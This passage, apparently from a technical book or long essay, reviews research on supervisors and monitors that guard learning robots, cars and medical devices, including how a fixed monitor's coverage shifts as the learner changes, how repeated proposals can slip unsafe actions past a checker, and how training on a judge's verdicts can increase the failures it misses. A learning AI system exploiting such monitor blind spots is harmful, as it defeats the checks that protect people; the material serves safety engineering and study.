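Suppose q is 0.05, c is 0.8, b is 1, D is 10 and g is 0.02. The gate then prevents 0.4 accidents per update on average. A two-week delay causes about 0.27 accidents, so the gate is worth having. A 30-day delay causes 0.57, so releasing updates at once would be safer. Few teams know these numbers, but the calculation shows that the case for a gate is strong when harmful updates are common or hard to notice once released, and weak when the version in use has a known fault that the update would fix. In an emergency, a team can often take the machine out of service while checking the repair, as long as people can manage without it.

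### An insulin pump that adapts to its user

For some products, checking every change centrally before it takes effect is impractical because each user needs different settings and those needs keep changing. One example is the iLet Bionic Pancreas, which reads a glucose sensor and calculates doses for an insulin pump. The FDA cleared it in May 2023 for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes.

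A user starts the iLet by entering only their body weight. The device then adjusts its dosing to their glucose readings. At meals, the user reports whether the amount of carbohydrate is usual, larger or smaller, and the device uses the glucose readings that follow to adjust its doses for similar meals. The doses therefore differ between users, but the rule for changing them is fixed, and users choose from a short list of glucose targets. The FDA reviewed the adaptation as part of the device, so an ordinary adjustment does not need another application.

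*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell and colleagues, 2022) tested the system on people aged 6 to 79 at 16 American centres. For 13 weeks, 219 participants used the device and 107 continued their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. The main measure was glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average blood glucose over roughly the previous three months. It fell from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent with the device and stayed at 7.7 per cent with usual care. After adjustment for differences between the groups, it was 0.5 percentage points lower with the device.

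The main danger of too much insulin is low glucose. Time spent at very low levels, below 54 milligrams per decilitre, was no worse with the device. Severe episodes, in which a person needs help from someone else, occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 person-years with the device and 10.8 with usual care, a difference that was not statistically significant. Over 13 weeks, those rates correspond to about ten episodes with the device and three with usual care, too few to show how the device affects the risk.

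The trial also compared the automated device with people's existing treatment, which for some involved no automation. The device controlled average glucose better than usual care, but the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from its adaptation, because no group used the same device with fixed settings.

The trial is still better evidence about learning than a test of one finished version. The researchers tested the rule on 219 people whose different bodies, meals and habits led it to adapt differently, and the regulator could judge the range of results. The same approach is harder for a hospital's robots. If they share one policy, there is only one course of learning to study, however many corridors they drive through. If they learn separately in the same building, one new floor surface could mislead them all.

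## Does the protection survive when the learner changes?

A hospital that updates its robots' driving software would like to keep the test results for their supervisor, which has not changed. The argument for keeping them rests on a short sum:

accident rate = rate of dangerous situations × (1 − coverage)

Coverage is the share of the learner's dangerous situations that the supervisor detects and averts. The earlier estimate of one supervisor failure in about 5,000 days combined coverage with the rate of dangerous situations. After an update to the learner, engineers would measure the new rate and reuse the old coverage. This would save a great deal of testing, because dangerous situations are much more common than accidents and so take less time to count.

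The calculation is correct for any single version of the learner. But the coverage figure may not hold for the next version, because coverage depends on both the supervisor and which dangerous situations the learner creates.

### How a fixed supervisor's coverage can change

Suppose the hospital robot gets into two kinds of danger. It heads for an obstacle in plain view 90 times a year, and the supervisor averts 99 per cent of those collisions. It also passes too close to a doorway as someone steps out 10 times a year, and the supervisor averts half of those collisions. The robot then has 0.9 + 5 = 5.9 accidents a year from 100 dangerous situations, so the supervisor's coverage is about 94 per cent.

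The robot then learns to avoid obstacles it can see, and that danger falls to 10 times a year. Applying the old coverage to the 20 remaining situations gives 1.2 accidents a year, but the true figure is 5.1, of which 0.1 come from obstacles and 5 from the doorway. Coverage has fallen to about 75 per cent, although the supervisor handles each kind of danger as well as before. If the robot has also learned to keep closer to the wall, so that the doorway danger rises from 10 to 14 times a year, there are 7.1 accidents, which is more than before the robot learned, even though it gets into danger only about a quarter as often.

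In general, if rᵢ is the rate of each kind of danger and cᵢ the supervisor's coverage of it,

accident rate = r₁(1 − c₁) + r₂(1 − c₂) + …

If the supervisor's coverage cᵢ of each kind of danger stays fixed, its overall coverage still falls whenever the dangers it handles well become rarer faster than the others. But the accident rate can rise only if at least one kind of danger becomes more common.

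*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) sets out the theory for ordinary software. A checker examines a program's inputs together with its outputs, so changing the program can change the cases it checks even when the inputs stay the same. In a simplified form of the paper's example, a program calculates sines and the checker raises an alarm if an answer is above 1, which no sine can be. If a faulty program answered 1.3 instead of 0.9, the checker would catch every such error, but it would catch none if another program answered 0.6 instead of 0.8.

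### A safer driver in a less safe car

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether this could happen to a learner that drives a car. They found no earlier study of how training a component affects its monitor.

The experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator, and a neural network saved at five stages of its training by reinforcement learning. The same monitor, which used no machine learning, supervised all five versions. It estimated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead from its own lidar sensor, and triggered emergency braking if the car came too close to stop in time.

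Each version of the network drove the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The car first drove each trip without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the recorded trip with the monitor running, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car and prevented the situation they wanted to study.

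These are the results with twice the default number of vehicles on the road:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.2784 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.1725 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.2204 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.2133 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.2040 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the crash rate fell by 26 per cent when the network drove alone but rose by 18 per cent when it drove with the monitor. An engineer who reused the coverage from stage 2 would have predicted 0.51 × 0.25 = 0.1275 crashes per km at stage 5, well below the real figure. Reusing that coverage underestimates the crash rate by an average of 39 per cent across the four levels of traffic.

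The car with the monitor also crashed more at stage 5 than at stage 2 in the other three levels of traffic, though the increase in the lightest traffic was only 4 per cent and could be chance. The monitor still helped at every stage, and the car with the monitor was safer at stage 5 than at stage 1. The network's own record did not show that training after stage 2 had made the car less safe.

In doubled traffic, the crashes that the monitor could avert fell from about 0.52 to 0.31 per km between stages 2 and 5, while those it could not avert rose from 0.17 to 0.20. Some situations that the monitor handled badly must have become more common. The network may have learned to drive faster, for example, leaving less room for emergency braking, but Terrosi and colleagues did not trace the cause.

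They present the result as proof that the effect exists and do not claim that it is common in real cars. Their car was immature and, even at its best, crashed about once every two kilometres in doubled traffic. They trained the network only once, so another training run might have gone differently. With their replay method, the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them, whereas a real car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. They counted a slow scrape against a fence the same as a fast collision with pedestrians.

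### Fewer failures that are harder to see

A robot study found a similar loss of coverage but a better outcome. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that had to put a 4-centimetre cube in a tray. A fixed vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question, used a picture from a low camera in front of the tray to judge whether the robot had succeeded. The model was only a monitor, since no fallback acted on its verdicts.

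Guan and colleagues focused on a failure they call a hover, in which the robot is still holding the cube above the tray's floor. The gap beneath the cube is obvious when the cube is above the rim, but the rim can hide it when the cube is lower. In a separate test on 40 scenes, the judge wrongly accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

The robot learned in rounds of 100 attempts. After each round, the researchers refitted its controller to the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. They did not use the judge's verdicts in training, so training did not reward the robot for fooling the judge. Over 20 repetitions, the success rate was 66.8 per cent without learning and 97.0 with it. The judge accepted 31.1 per cent of hovers without learning and 50.0 with it. Guan and colleagues call this coverage shift, meaning that a fixed monitor's detection rate changes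 because the learner now fails in different ways.

Yet accepted hovers fell from 5.0 to 0.9 per cent of all attempts. The counts show why. Each column covers 10,000 attempts.

| | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers at or above the rim | 1,093 | 84 |
| – accepted by the judge | 66 | 4 |
| Hovers below the rim | 499 | 91 |
| – accepted by the judge | 431 | 82 |

Both kinds of hover became rarer, so fewer got past the judge. The easy kind fell by 92 per cent and the hard kind by 82 per cent, so hard hovers made up a larger share of those that remained. The judge's error rate within each kind barely changed.

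The same calculation explains the difference between the two experiments. In doubled traffic, the share of dangerous situations that the car's monitor missed rose from 25 to 40 per cent, a factor of 1.6, and the share of hovers that the robot's judge missed rose by the same factor. But the car's crashes without its monitor fell only by a factor of 1.35, too little to compensate, while the robot's hovers fell by a factor of nine. A fall in coverage therefore makes a system less safe only when it outweighs the learner's improvement, and engineers can tell whether it does only by measuring both.

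The robot result also comes from a narrow test, a simulation with one judge, one task and one camera position. The controller was a script with a few adjustable numbers, and a control group showed that part of the effect came from how the researchers adjusted them. When they refitted the controller to all its attempts, good and bad, its success rate stayed at 66.7 per cent, but the share of hovers the judge accepted still rose to 41.4 per cent. More than half of the increase may therefore not have come from learning to succeed. The script also used the same height settings whether or not the robot let go of the cube, so learning to place the cube lower may have lowered the hovers too, a link that a neural network might not have.

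Terrosi and colleagues asked, but did not test, whether training a learner on its monitor's alerts would reduce coverage further. This matters for designs that also use the supervisor's output to train the learner. Other experiments by Guan and colleagues are relevant because the judge's verdicts determined which attempts the robot learned from. They covered seven combinations of judge, task and camera in which the judge had a known blind spot. In six, robots trained on the judge's verdicts ended with more of the failures it tended to miss than robots trained on true successes, by 0.6 to 14 percentage points. In most cases these failures still became rarer than at the start, but in one combination they became more common.

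### Measuring again after each change

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to assess the learner and its monitor together at every change. An update gate could require this. Guan and colleagues recommend testing the monitor on the failures that the current learner produces, with extra cases near the boundary between success and failure. They also advise reporting the failures the monitor misses both as a share of all failures and as a share of all attempts, because either figure alone can be misleading.

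Testing the judge takes more attempts as the learner improves. The robot needed about 630 attempts to produce 100 hovers for the test before learning, and about 5,700 afterwards. A hospital robot that gets into a dangerous situation once every 100 days would take 10,000 days to produce 100 of them, so engineers would have to rely on simulation or on many robots that share one policy.

Another option is to let the monitor learn as well. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) used 434 recorded runs of real robot arms to study monitors that predict whether a robot is about to fail. They scored each monitor by how often it gave a failing run a higher risk than a successful run of the same task, so guessing scores 0.5. A monitor trained before deployment and then frozen scored 0.62 on its original task and 0.536 after the robot switched to another. When the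 researchers refitted the monitor's last layer after every run, based on whether the run had succeeded, it scored 0.656.

Each switch changed both the task and the robot's policy, so the drop cannot be attributed to the new policy alone. A score of 0.656 is poor for a safety device, because it means the monitor ranks a successful run and a failing one in the wrong order about a third of the time. Engineers would have to keep retesting the monitor as well as the learner.

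A supervisor that relies on statistics can also allow for the learner's changes in advance. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with machines whose surroundings react to them, as people do when a robot approaches. The planner keeps a safety distance that it calibrated on data from the current policy. Each update invalidates that calibration, so the method enlarges the distance by

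β × (largest difference between the new policy and the old one),

where β limits how much a change of policy can increase the error in predicting the surroundings. If β is 2 and the largest difference is 0.05, a distance of 0.50 metres becomes 0.60. The new policy has to be safe at the larger distance before the machine uses it. The method needs a trustworthy value for β, and a large update may require so much room that no useful plan is left. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) similarly recalibrates the margin of a safety filter on fresh runs after each update.

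### How retries multiply a small error

A learner can also defeat a supervisor's measured error rate by making more proposals. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) illustrates this with a simple calculation.

Suppose a robot faces a crowded hall that it cannot cross safely. It proposes a route, and the supervisor checks the route with a test that wrongly passes an unsafe one 5 per cent of the time. If the supervisor refuses the route, the robot proposes another, and it takes the first one that passes. When the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k unsafe routes passes is

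1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ,

which is 5 per cent for one proposal, 40 per cent for ten and 92 per cent for fifty. The robot need not be trying to get round the supervisor. It only has to keep asking, as many planners do after a refusal. The redesigned Simplex supervisor for cars, which sends back the limits that an action broke and lets the driving software try again, deliberately allows this.

This figure depends on the errors being independent. The risk stays at 5 per cent if all ten tests share one faulty reading, because they then pass or fail together, and it reaches 50 per cent if no two errors ever occur together. Engineers who do not know how the errors are related can divide the allowed risk by the number of proposals. For ten proposals, an error rate of 0.5 per cent per test keeps the total risk to at most 5 per cent, however the errors are related. This works only if the learner makes no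 more than ten proposals, and a learner that changes in operation may come to make a hundred.

### Certifying the whole set of allowed actions

In Wan and colleagues' solution, the supervisor works out the complete set of actions it will allow, without relying on any information from the learner. The learner may then choose any action in the set. If the learner proposes anything else, the fallback takes over. The relevant error rate is the chance that the set contains any unsafe action.

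Suppose the supervisor's set of permitted actions has a 5 per cent chance of being unsound at a given decision. The fiftieth proposal is no more dangerous than the first, because the supervisor compares every proposal with the same set. The learner can pick an unsafe action from the set only if the set is unsound, and a learner that knew everything would then find the flaw every time. The highest probability of an unsafe proposal being carried out, over all possible learners, is therefore exactly the probability that the set is unsound.

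This is the first half of what Wan and colleagues call their separation theorem, because it separates the guarantee from the learner. The second half covers a whole period of operation. If αₜ bounds the chance of an unsound set at step t, and η bounds the chance that the safety argument made at design time is wrong, then

probability of a safety violation ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + η.

The bound holds for every learner, including one that changes partway through or searches for flaws. A worse learner makes the fallback take over more often, which reduces performance but does not raise the bound.

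Small error probabilities can still add up over many decisions. A supervisor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so an error rate of one in a million per decision allows up to a 3.6 per cent chance of a violation in that hour. Wan and colleagues therefore advise using statistics only to estimate the machine's state, such as its speed and the gap ahead, as a range that contains the true values with high probability throughout the period. A fixed calculation should then find the actions that are safe for every state in that range. If the range contains the true values, those actions are safe, and the individual decisions add no risk of their own. However, the range has to be right for all the measured quantities at once. With 13 independent quantities and a 95 per cent interval for each, the chance that every interval is correct is only 51 per cent.

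The theorem depends on conditions that designers can break by accident:

- The learner must have no other way to control the machine, as the braking proof also required.
- The set must stay sound whatever information the learner supplies. A supervisor may safely narrow the set to the actions that the learner suggests, but it must not skip a check because the learner reports high confidence.
- The fallback and the design-time argument must hold for every learner, with a failure probability of at most η.

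The redesigned Simplex supervisor for cars may not meet the second condition, because it uses the neural network's own estimate of where the lanes are. The supervisor's guarantee holds for later versions of the network only if engineers can also bound the errors in those versions' lane estimates.

Wan and colleagues show that the original Simplex design and shielding are special cases in which the supervisor knows the machine's state and applies a fixed rule. This confirms the earlier argument that a learner may change freely behind such a supervisor. Their work is theoretical, and they assume that engineers can calculate the safe actions. They also prove that incomplete observations limit how reliable and useful any supervisor can be.

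### Guarantees and averages

The car experiment does not contradict the theorem, because its monitor's coverage was an average over one learner's failures, not a guarantee. The monitor averted 75 per cent of the crashes that one version of the network would have caused in doubled traffic. Its coverage would have been close to zero for a network that got into only the situations the monitor handled badly. The braking proof for a Simplex supervisor is a worst-case claim that covers every action the learner could propose, so it does not depend on how often the learner proposes each one.

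*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reached a related conclusion about shutdown systems for nuclear reactors. The Sizewell B plant in England has two such systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. One relies on about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and much simpler.

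Engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of a complex system and a simple one to find the probability that both fail, because a demand that is difficult for one is likely to be difficult for the other. But a very simple system may have no design faults, and Littlewood and Rushby prove that engineers can instead multiply the probability that the complex system fails by the probability that the simple one has a design fault. If the complex system fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

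For a learner and its supervisor, this suggests a safer way to do the original calculation. The chance that the supervisor has a design fault does not depend on which dangers the learner creates, so after an update engineers could keep their estimate of that chance and re-estimate only the learner's failure rate. They would need strong evidence, such as a formal proof, that the supervisor is probably perfect. A monitor that misses a quarter of crashes would not qualify. Littlewood and Rushby's calculation also leaves out hardware failures.

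Even a perfect design depends on assumptions about brakes, sensors and floors. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) tested a shield whose model of the machine had become outdated. Collisions occurred mainly when the real braking force was low or the mass was high. Correcting the shield's parameters eliminated the collisions across the whole range tested, but the shield then had to intervene more often when the brakes were weak.

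The learner can also change how often such an assumption fails. Suppose a supervisor's proof assumes a minimum grip, and the floor provides less than that on one trip in 10,000 along the robot's usual routes. If the robot learns a short cut along the corridor past the laundry, it may meet such a floor on one trip in 100. The proof is still valid, but its assumption now fails a hundred times as often. An engineer who took η from the old routes has again used an average measured on one learner. To make η hold for every learner, the hospital would have to keep the robot out of that corridor in a way the robot cannot change, or design the supervisor for the slipperiest floor in the building.

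## Can the supervisor know enough to judge?

A supervisor designed for the slipperiest floor in the building makes the robot drive slowly everywhere else. A supervisor that reliably measured grip could let the robot drive faster on dry floors, but speed and distance sensors do not measure grip.

### When two situations look alike

Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, one metre from an obstacle, and the learner proposes to hold that speed for another tenth of a second. That would leave a gap of 0.85 metres. On dry vinyl the robot needs 0.38 metres to stop, so the proposal is safe. On a wet floor it needs 0.91 metres, so the supervisor has to brake now. The correct decision depends on the floor, but the speed and distance readings are the same in both cases.

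Wan and colleagues prove a limit on every supervisor in this position. For an action that is safe in one situation and unsafe in another,

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

- α is the risk of wrong admission, meaning the probability that the supervisor's permitted set contains an unsafe action when the situation is the dangerous one.
- β is the loss of usefulness, meaning the probability that the supervisor refuses the safe action when the situation is the harmless one.
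- δ is how well the readings distinguish the two situations. It is the largest difference between the situations in the probability of any event in the readings. It is 0 if the readings follow the same pattern in both and 1 if they never overlap.

A camera that detects shine might help the robot. Suppose it reports shine on 60 per cent of wet floors and 40 per cent of dry ones, since dry floors may be polished. Then δ is 0.2, so α and β must add up to at least 0.8. A supervisor that lets the robot continue whenever the camera reports no shine would wrongly let it continue on 40 per cent of wet floors and wrongly stop it on 40 per cent of dry ones. These error rates add up to 0.8, the minimum possible.

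If the hospital accepts a risk of only 1 per cent, β must be at least 0.79, so the robot may continue on at most 21 per cent of dry floors. With this camera, it could continue on only 1.5 per cent of them, because to cut the risk from 40 per cent to 1, the supervisor would have to let it continue in just one in forty of the cases without shine.

The proof starts from the dangerous situation, where the supervisor permits the action with probability at most α. Its decision depends only on its readings, so in the harmless situation that probability can be higher by at most δ. The supervisor therefore permits the safe action with probability at most α + δ. That probability is 1 − β, so α + β must be at least 1 − δ. This limit applies to every algorithm, because the proof holds for any way of processing the readings.

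More readings can raise δ only if they add information. A majority vote over 25 pictures would raise it from 0.2 to about 0.69 if the camera's errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because a polished floor looks shiny in every picture. The robot could instead tap its brakes and measure how much the wheels slip. Wan and colleagues allow for such probing, but if every test the machine can perform produces the same distribution of readings in both situations, δ stays at zero no matter how many tests it runs.

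Safe operation is still possible despite this limit. The hospital can close a corridor while cleaners mop it, so that the robot never encounters the dangerous situation. The supervisor can also restrict the robot to actions that are safe in both situations. At 0.5 metres per second, for example, the robot needs only about 0.13 metres to stop even on the wet floor. If no proposed action is safe in both, the fallback can take over, provided it works in both. With such a supervisor, better sensors mainly improve performance, because the supervisor can rule out more dangers and so permit more actions.

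### When the model is out of date

A supervisor with perfect readings can still act too late if its model of the machine is wrong. The car in the earlier example needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second when its brakes exert 8,000 newtons. If wear reduces the force to 5,000 newtons, it needs 40 metres. A supervisor that still uses the old figure begins to brake 15 metres too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second. A heavy load has the same effect, since a car loaded to 1,600 kg needs 40 metres even with good brakes.

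Designers could make the supervisor assume 5,000 newtons from the start, but the car would brake 15 metres earlier than necessary while its brakes were good. They could instead update the supervisor's model. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* tested this approach in simulation. The researchers trained a small vehicle to reach a goal among ten round obstacles, with a shield that used the same stopping-distance formula as the car.

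The vehicle trained with a braking force of 2 units and a mass of 1. The researchers then varied the force from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6, and ran each of five trained controllers for 100 episodes at every setting. At the lowest force, the vehicle needs four times the stopping distance that the old shield allows for.

Correcting the shield ended the collisions but led to more interventions when the brakes were weak. With stronger brakes, the corrected shield gave the vehicle more freedom, and it reached the goal more often. Retraining the controllers behind the corrected shield helped when the vehicle could accelerate harder than before but otherwise made little difference, which the researchers attribute partly to the vehicle's simplicity.

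The experiment shows that correct numbers restore the protection, but it doesn't show how to obtain them, because the simulator gave the shield the new force and mass directly. In the researchers' framework, a change to one engineering model of the machine automatically updates the shield. This suits a redesign, where engineers know the new values, but someone has to measure brake wear before entering it in a model.

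### Monitors that are themselves learned

Engineers often have no formula to correct when a machine has to recognise hazards in camera images. They can require a car to keep a minimum distance from pedestrians, but they cannot easily turn that into a rule about pixels. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives this difficulty as one reason for using monitors that learn from data. Bensalem and colleagues distinguish systems with a clear safety specification, where a monitor can act as an alarm, from systems with only samples, where the monitor has to predict whether the current input is safe.

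A monitor of this kind has no correct answers to check against during operation, because nobody labels the images as they arrive. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) proposes using machine learning to build the monitor. Before deployment, engineers can compare a network's answers with the truth on labelled images, including blurred or dark ones, and train a monitor to predict when the network will be wrong. The monitor in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* instead uses a sequence of observations to predict whether the machine is about to leave the conditions in which its learned components are safe to use. Either way, the warning has to come early enough for the machine or its user to act, as *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024)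 points out.

Raising an alarm whenever an input looks unlike the training data is simpler, but it works poorly. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to balance a pole on a cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. With many of these settings, the movements were very unlike those in training, but the pole stayed well within its safe limits, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would have stopped the cart needlessly. Such an alarm can also miss danger in a familiar scene, as when someone steps out of a doorway that the robot passes every day.

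Lin and colleagues therefore built a monitor that forecasts danger directly. It uses a vehicle's last five states to predict the next five, then finds the smallest predicted gap to any obstacle. It raises an alarm if that gap, minus the required clearance, is smaller than a margin for forecasting error. Five steps later, the monitor compares the forecast with the vehicle's actual path and adjusts the margin. The margin grows when the error exceeds it and shrinks slightly otherwise, so over time about one error in ten exceeds it.

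This guarantee holds however much conditions change, but only as a long-run average. With the settings in the experiments, the margin is guaranteed to be large enough at 79.5 per cent of the first 200 steps, and this figure approaches 90 per cent only later. The failures could also cluster where the margin matters most, such as at sharp corners.

To limit false alarms, Lin and colleagues also trained new forecasters on cases with large errors, kept the old ones, and had the monitor choose between them. They tested the design on a simulated car that had lost five of its 21 lidar beams:

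| Monitor | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 48% | 100% |
| With the adjustable margin | 56% | 92% |
| With the margin and new forecasters | 94% | 76% |

On a track with five other cars, the full design predicted 98 per cent of violations, but only 59 per cent of its alarms were correct. In both tests the monitor had error-free information about the map, the vehicle and the obstacles, so the results don't show how well it works with imperfect sensing. Lin and colleagues suggest using the monitor with a controller that learns in operation, but they did not test this.

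### Measuring what a monitor contributes

A monitor can detect many errors and still add little safety. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define the three measures mentioned earlier by comparing a monitored machine with the same machine without its monitor and with one whose perception is perfect:

- Safety gain is the safety of the monitored machine minus that of the unmonitored one.
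- Residual hazard is the safety of the machine with perfect perception minus that of the monitored one.
- Availability cost is the task performance lost by adding the monitor.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored machine. Two experiments by Guerin and colleagues show that these values depend heavily on how engineers score safety.

| Experiment and scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
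|---|---|---|---|
| Car, scored by perception errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car, scored by accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone, scored by unsafe landing sites rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | – |
| Drone, scored by the site finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | – |

In the car experiment, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars in 53 simulated runs with various image faults. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or detected objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible. When scored by perception errors, the monitor seems to remove about three-quarters of the hazard with little downside. But it prevented only about four of eight accidents and cut availability by 80 per cent.

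The drone had to make an emergency landing in a city. When its monitor wrongly rejected a safe site, there was sometimes no other, so a false alarm could cause harm. The monitor removed about 80 per cent of the hazard according to one score and one third according to the other.

Guerin and colleagues stress that such results apply only to the model and conditions tested. A change in the learner can make the results out of date. In Terrosi and colleagues' driving experiment, the coverage of a monitor that used no machine learning shifted when the learner changed.

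### Auditing a learned safety certificate

Engineers can also check the safety argument while the machine is running. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, do this for machines whose movements are partly random. Their certificate is a function B that rises towards danger, unlike h in the braking example, which falls. B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance that the machine ever becomes unsafe is at most B's starting value. For example, if B starts at 0.02, the risk is at most 2 per cent.

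The condition on the average is the one that can fail without anyone noticing. A network that learned B from samples may break it in states the samples missed, and a change in the surroundings may break it anywhere. The audit tests the condition by placing imaginary bets against it. A score starts at 1, and at each step

new score = old score × (1 + λ × change in B).

The stake, λ, depends only on earlier steps. It is larger when B has recently been rising, zero when B has been falling, and capped so that the score can't go negative. With a stake of 20, a rise in B from 0.02 to 0.03 multiplies the score by 1.2, and an equal fall multiplies it by 0.8. Multiplying by 1.2 seventeen times in a row would take the score past 20.

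If the certificate is valid, these bets do not make money on average, and the score has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 in an episode, however often the monitor checks. If the audit raises an alarm at 20, there could therefore be as many as five false alarms on average over 100 episodes. Engineers could raise the threshold to 2,000 to keep the chance of any false alarm across all 100 episodes to 5 per cent, but the audit would then take longer to detect a real problem.

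The guarantee limits false alarms and does not limit missed dangers. The audit looks for evidence that the certificate is wrong, which is different from predicting an accident. The experiments illustrate the gap between the two:

| Machine | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe runs without a stop | Unsafe runs with a stop at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated system with an added disturbance | 47.3% | 0% | 0% |
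| Simulated system with a badly learned certificate | 46.7% | 42.9% | 22.7% |
| Robot arm with faults | 76.1% | 46.1% | 10.6% |

The disturbance made the first system's certificate invalid, so the alarms were correct, but the system never became unsafe. In separate tests with valid certificates, the highest false-alarm rate across 1,000 starting states was 0.9 per cent at the standard threshold, well below the permitted 5 per cent.

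A large pre-trained model controlled the arm, turning images and instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and place a bottle on a rack. The researchers introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 90 degrees or pushing its hand with a constant force, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left its workspace. Of 180 faulty runs, 83 were unsafe without the stop and 19 with it. The fault-free runs triggered no alarms.

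Some of the faults took the arm out of its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the audit had gathered enough evidence. This happened even though the researchers had lowered the threshold for early alarms, which by their formula allows false alarms in up to about 27 per cent of runs. With a constant threshold, 22.2 per cent of the faulty runs were unsafe despite the stop. The audit is therefore better suited to detecting a certificate that has gradually become wrong than a sudden danger, which still needs a supervisor that reacts at once.

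The stop did not help the arm complete its task, which it did in only 12 of the faulty runs without the stop and 10 with it. After the researchers used the recorded runs to correct the arm's actions, it completed its task in 56.1 per cent of runs, and only one run was unsafe. In the simulated system with the disturbance, they retrained only the certificate, and the alarms disappeared. That is reassuring if the new certificate is valid, but the absence of alarms does not prove that it is, as with the repair method described earlier.

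### What checks a supervisor that has to change?

Correcting a shield, training a new forecaster and retraining a certificate all change the supervisor. Relying on a supervisor made sense because engineers could verify it once and leave it unchanged while the learner changed. If the supervisor also has to change, something must check those changes. If another learned monitor does the checking, it may also need updates, which would need to be checked too.

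The learner can also affect the data that the supervisor learns from. A robot that has learned to brake gently produces no evidence about what its brakes can do in an emergency, so a supervisor that estimates braking force from those gentle stops could be badly wrong in one. Wan and colleagues require such estimates to be valid whatever the learner does. An estimate that follows from known limits on sensor noise meets this requirement, but one calibrated only on runs with a particular learner may not.

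The best reply is to keep the supervisor's core small and fixed, and to state everything that may change as an explicit assumption. For the car, the core could be the rule to brake when the gap is less than mv²/(2F) plus a margin. Engineers would verify this rule once, for all braking forces F between, say, 4,000 and 9,000 newtons. A later measurement would then change the value of F but not the program. If the force fell below 4,000 newtons, the proof would no longer apply, and the car would have to stay out of service.

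An update could still supply a wrong value of F, and a value that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low. A lower value makes the car brake earlier, so the supervisor could adopt it at once, although this would not save a car already too close to an obstacle. A higher value allows the car to brake later, so it should first pass an update gate.

The assumptions themselves need monitors. In a position paper, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose to estimate, during operation, how likely it is that each assumption behind a proof still holds. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. They list six assumptions:

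1. The vehicle is in one of the starting states that the proof covers.
2. It moves as the model predicts.
3. Its error in measuring the distance to an obstacle is within a stated bound.
4. Its errors in measuring the distance and direction of the pipeline are within stated bounds.
5. It misses no obstacles.
6. It reports no obstacles that are not there.

Assumptions 3 and 6 are irrelevant while the vehicle reports no obstacle, and assumption 5 is irrelevant while it reports one. (This follows the paper's explanation, but its formula swaps 5 and 6.) If each assumption has a 98 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is at least 88 per cent, and the chance that the four relevant ones hold while no obstacle is reported is at least 92 per cent. These figures are valid even if one cause, such as murky water, breaks several assumptions together.

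The result is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe, because a broken assumption does not always lead to an accident. Ruchkin and colleagues had not yet implemented the whole approach, and they left open how the vehicle should respond when confidence falls. It could hand control to a fallback, provided the fallback does not depend on the failed assumption.

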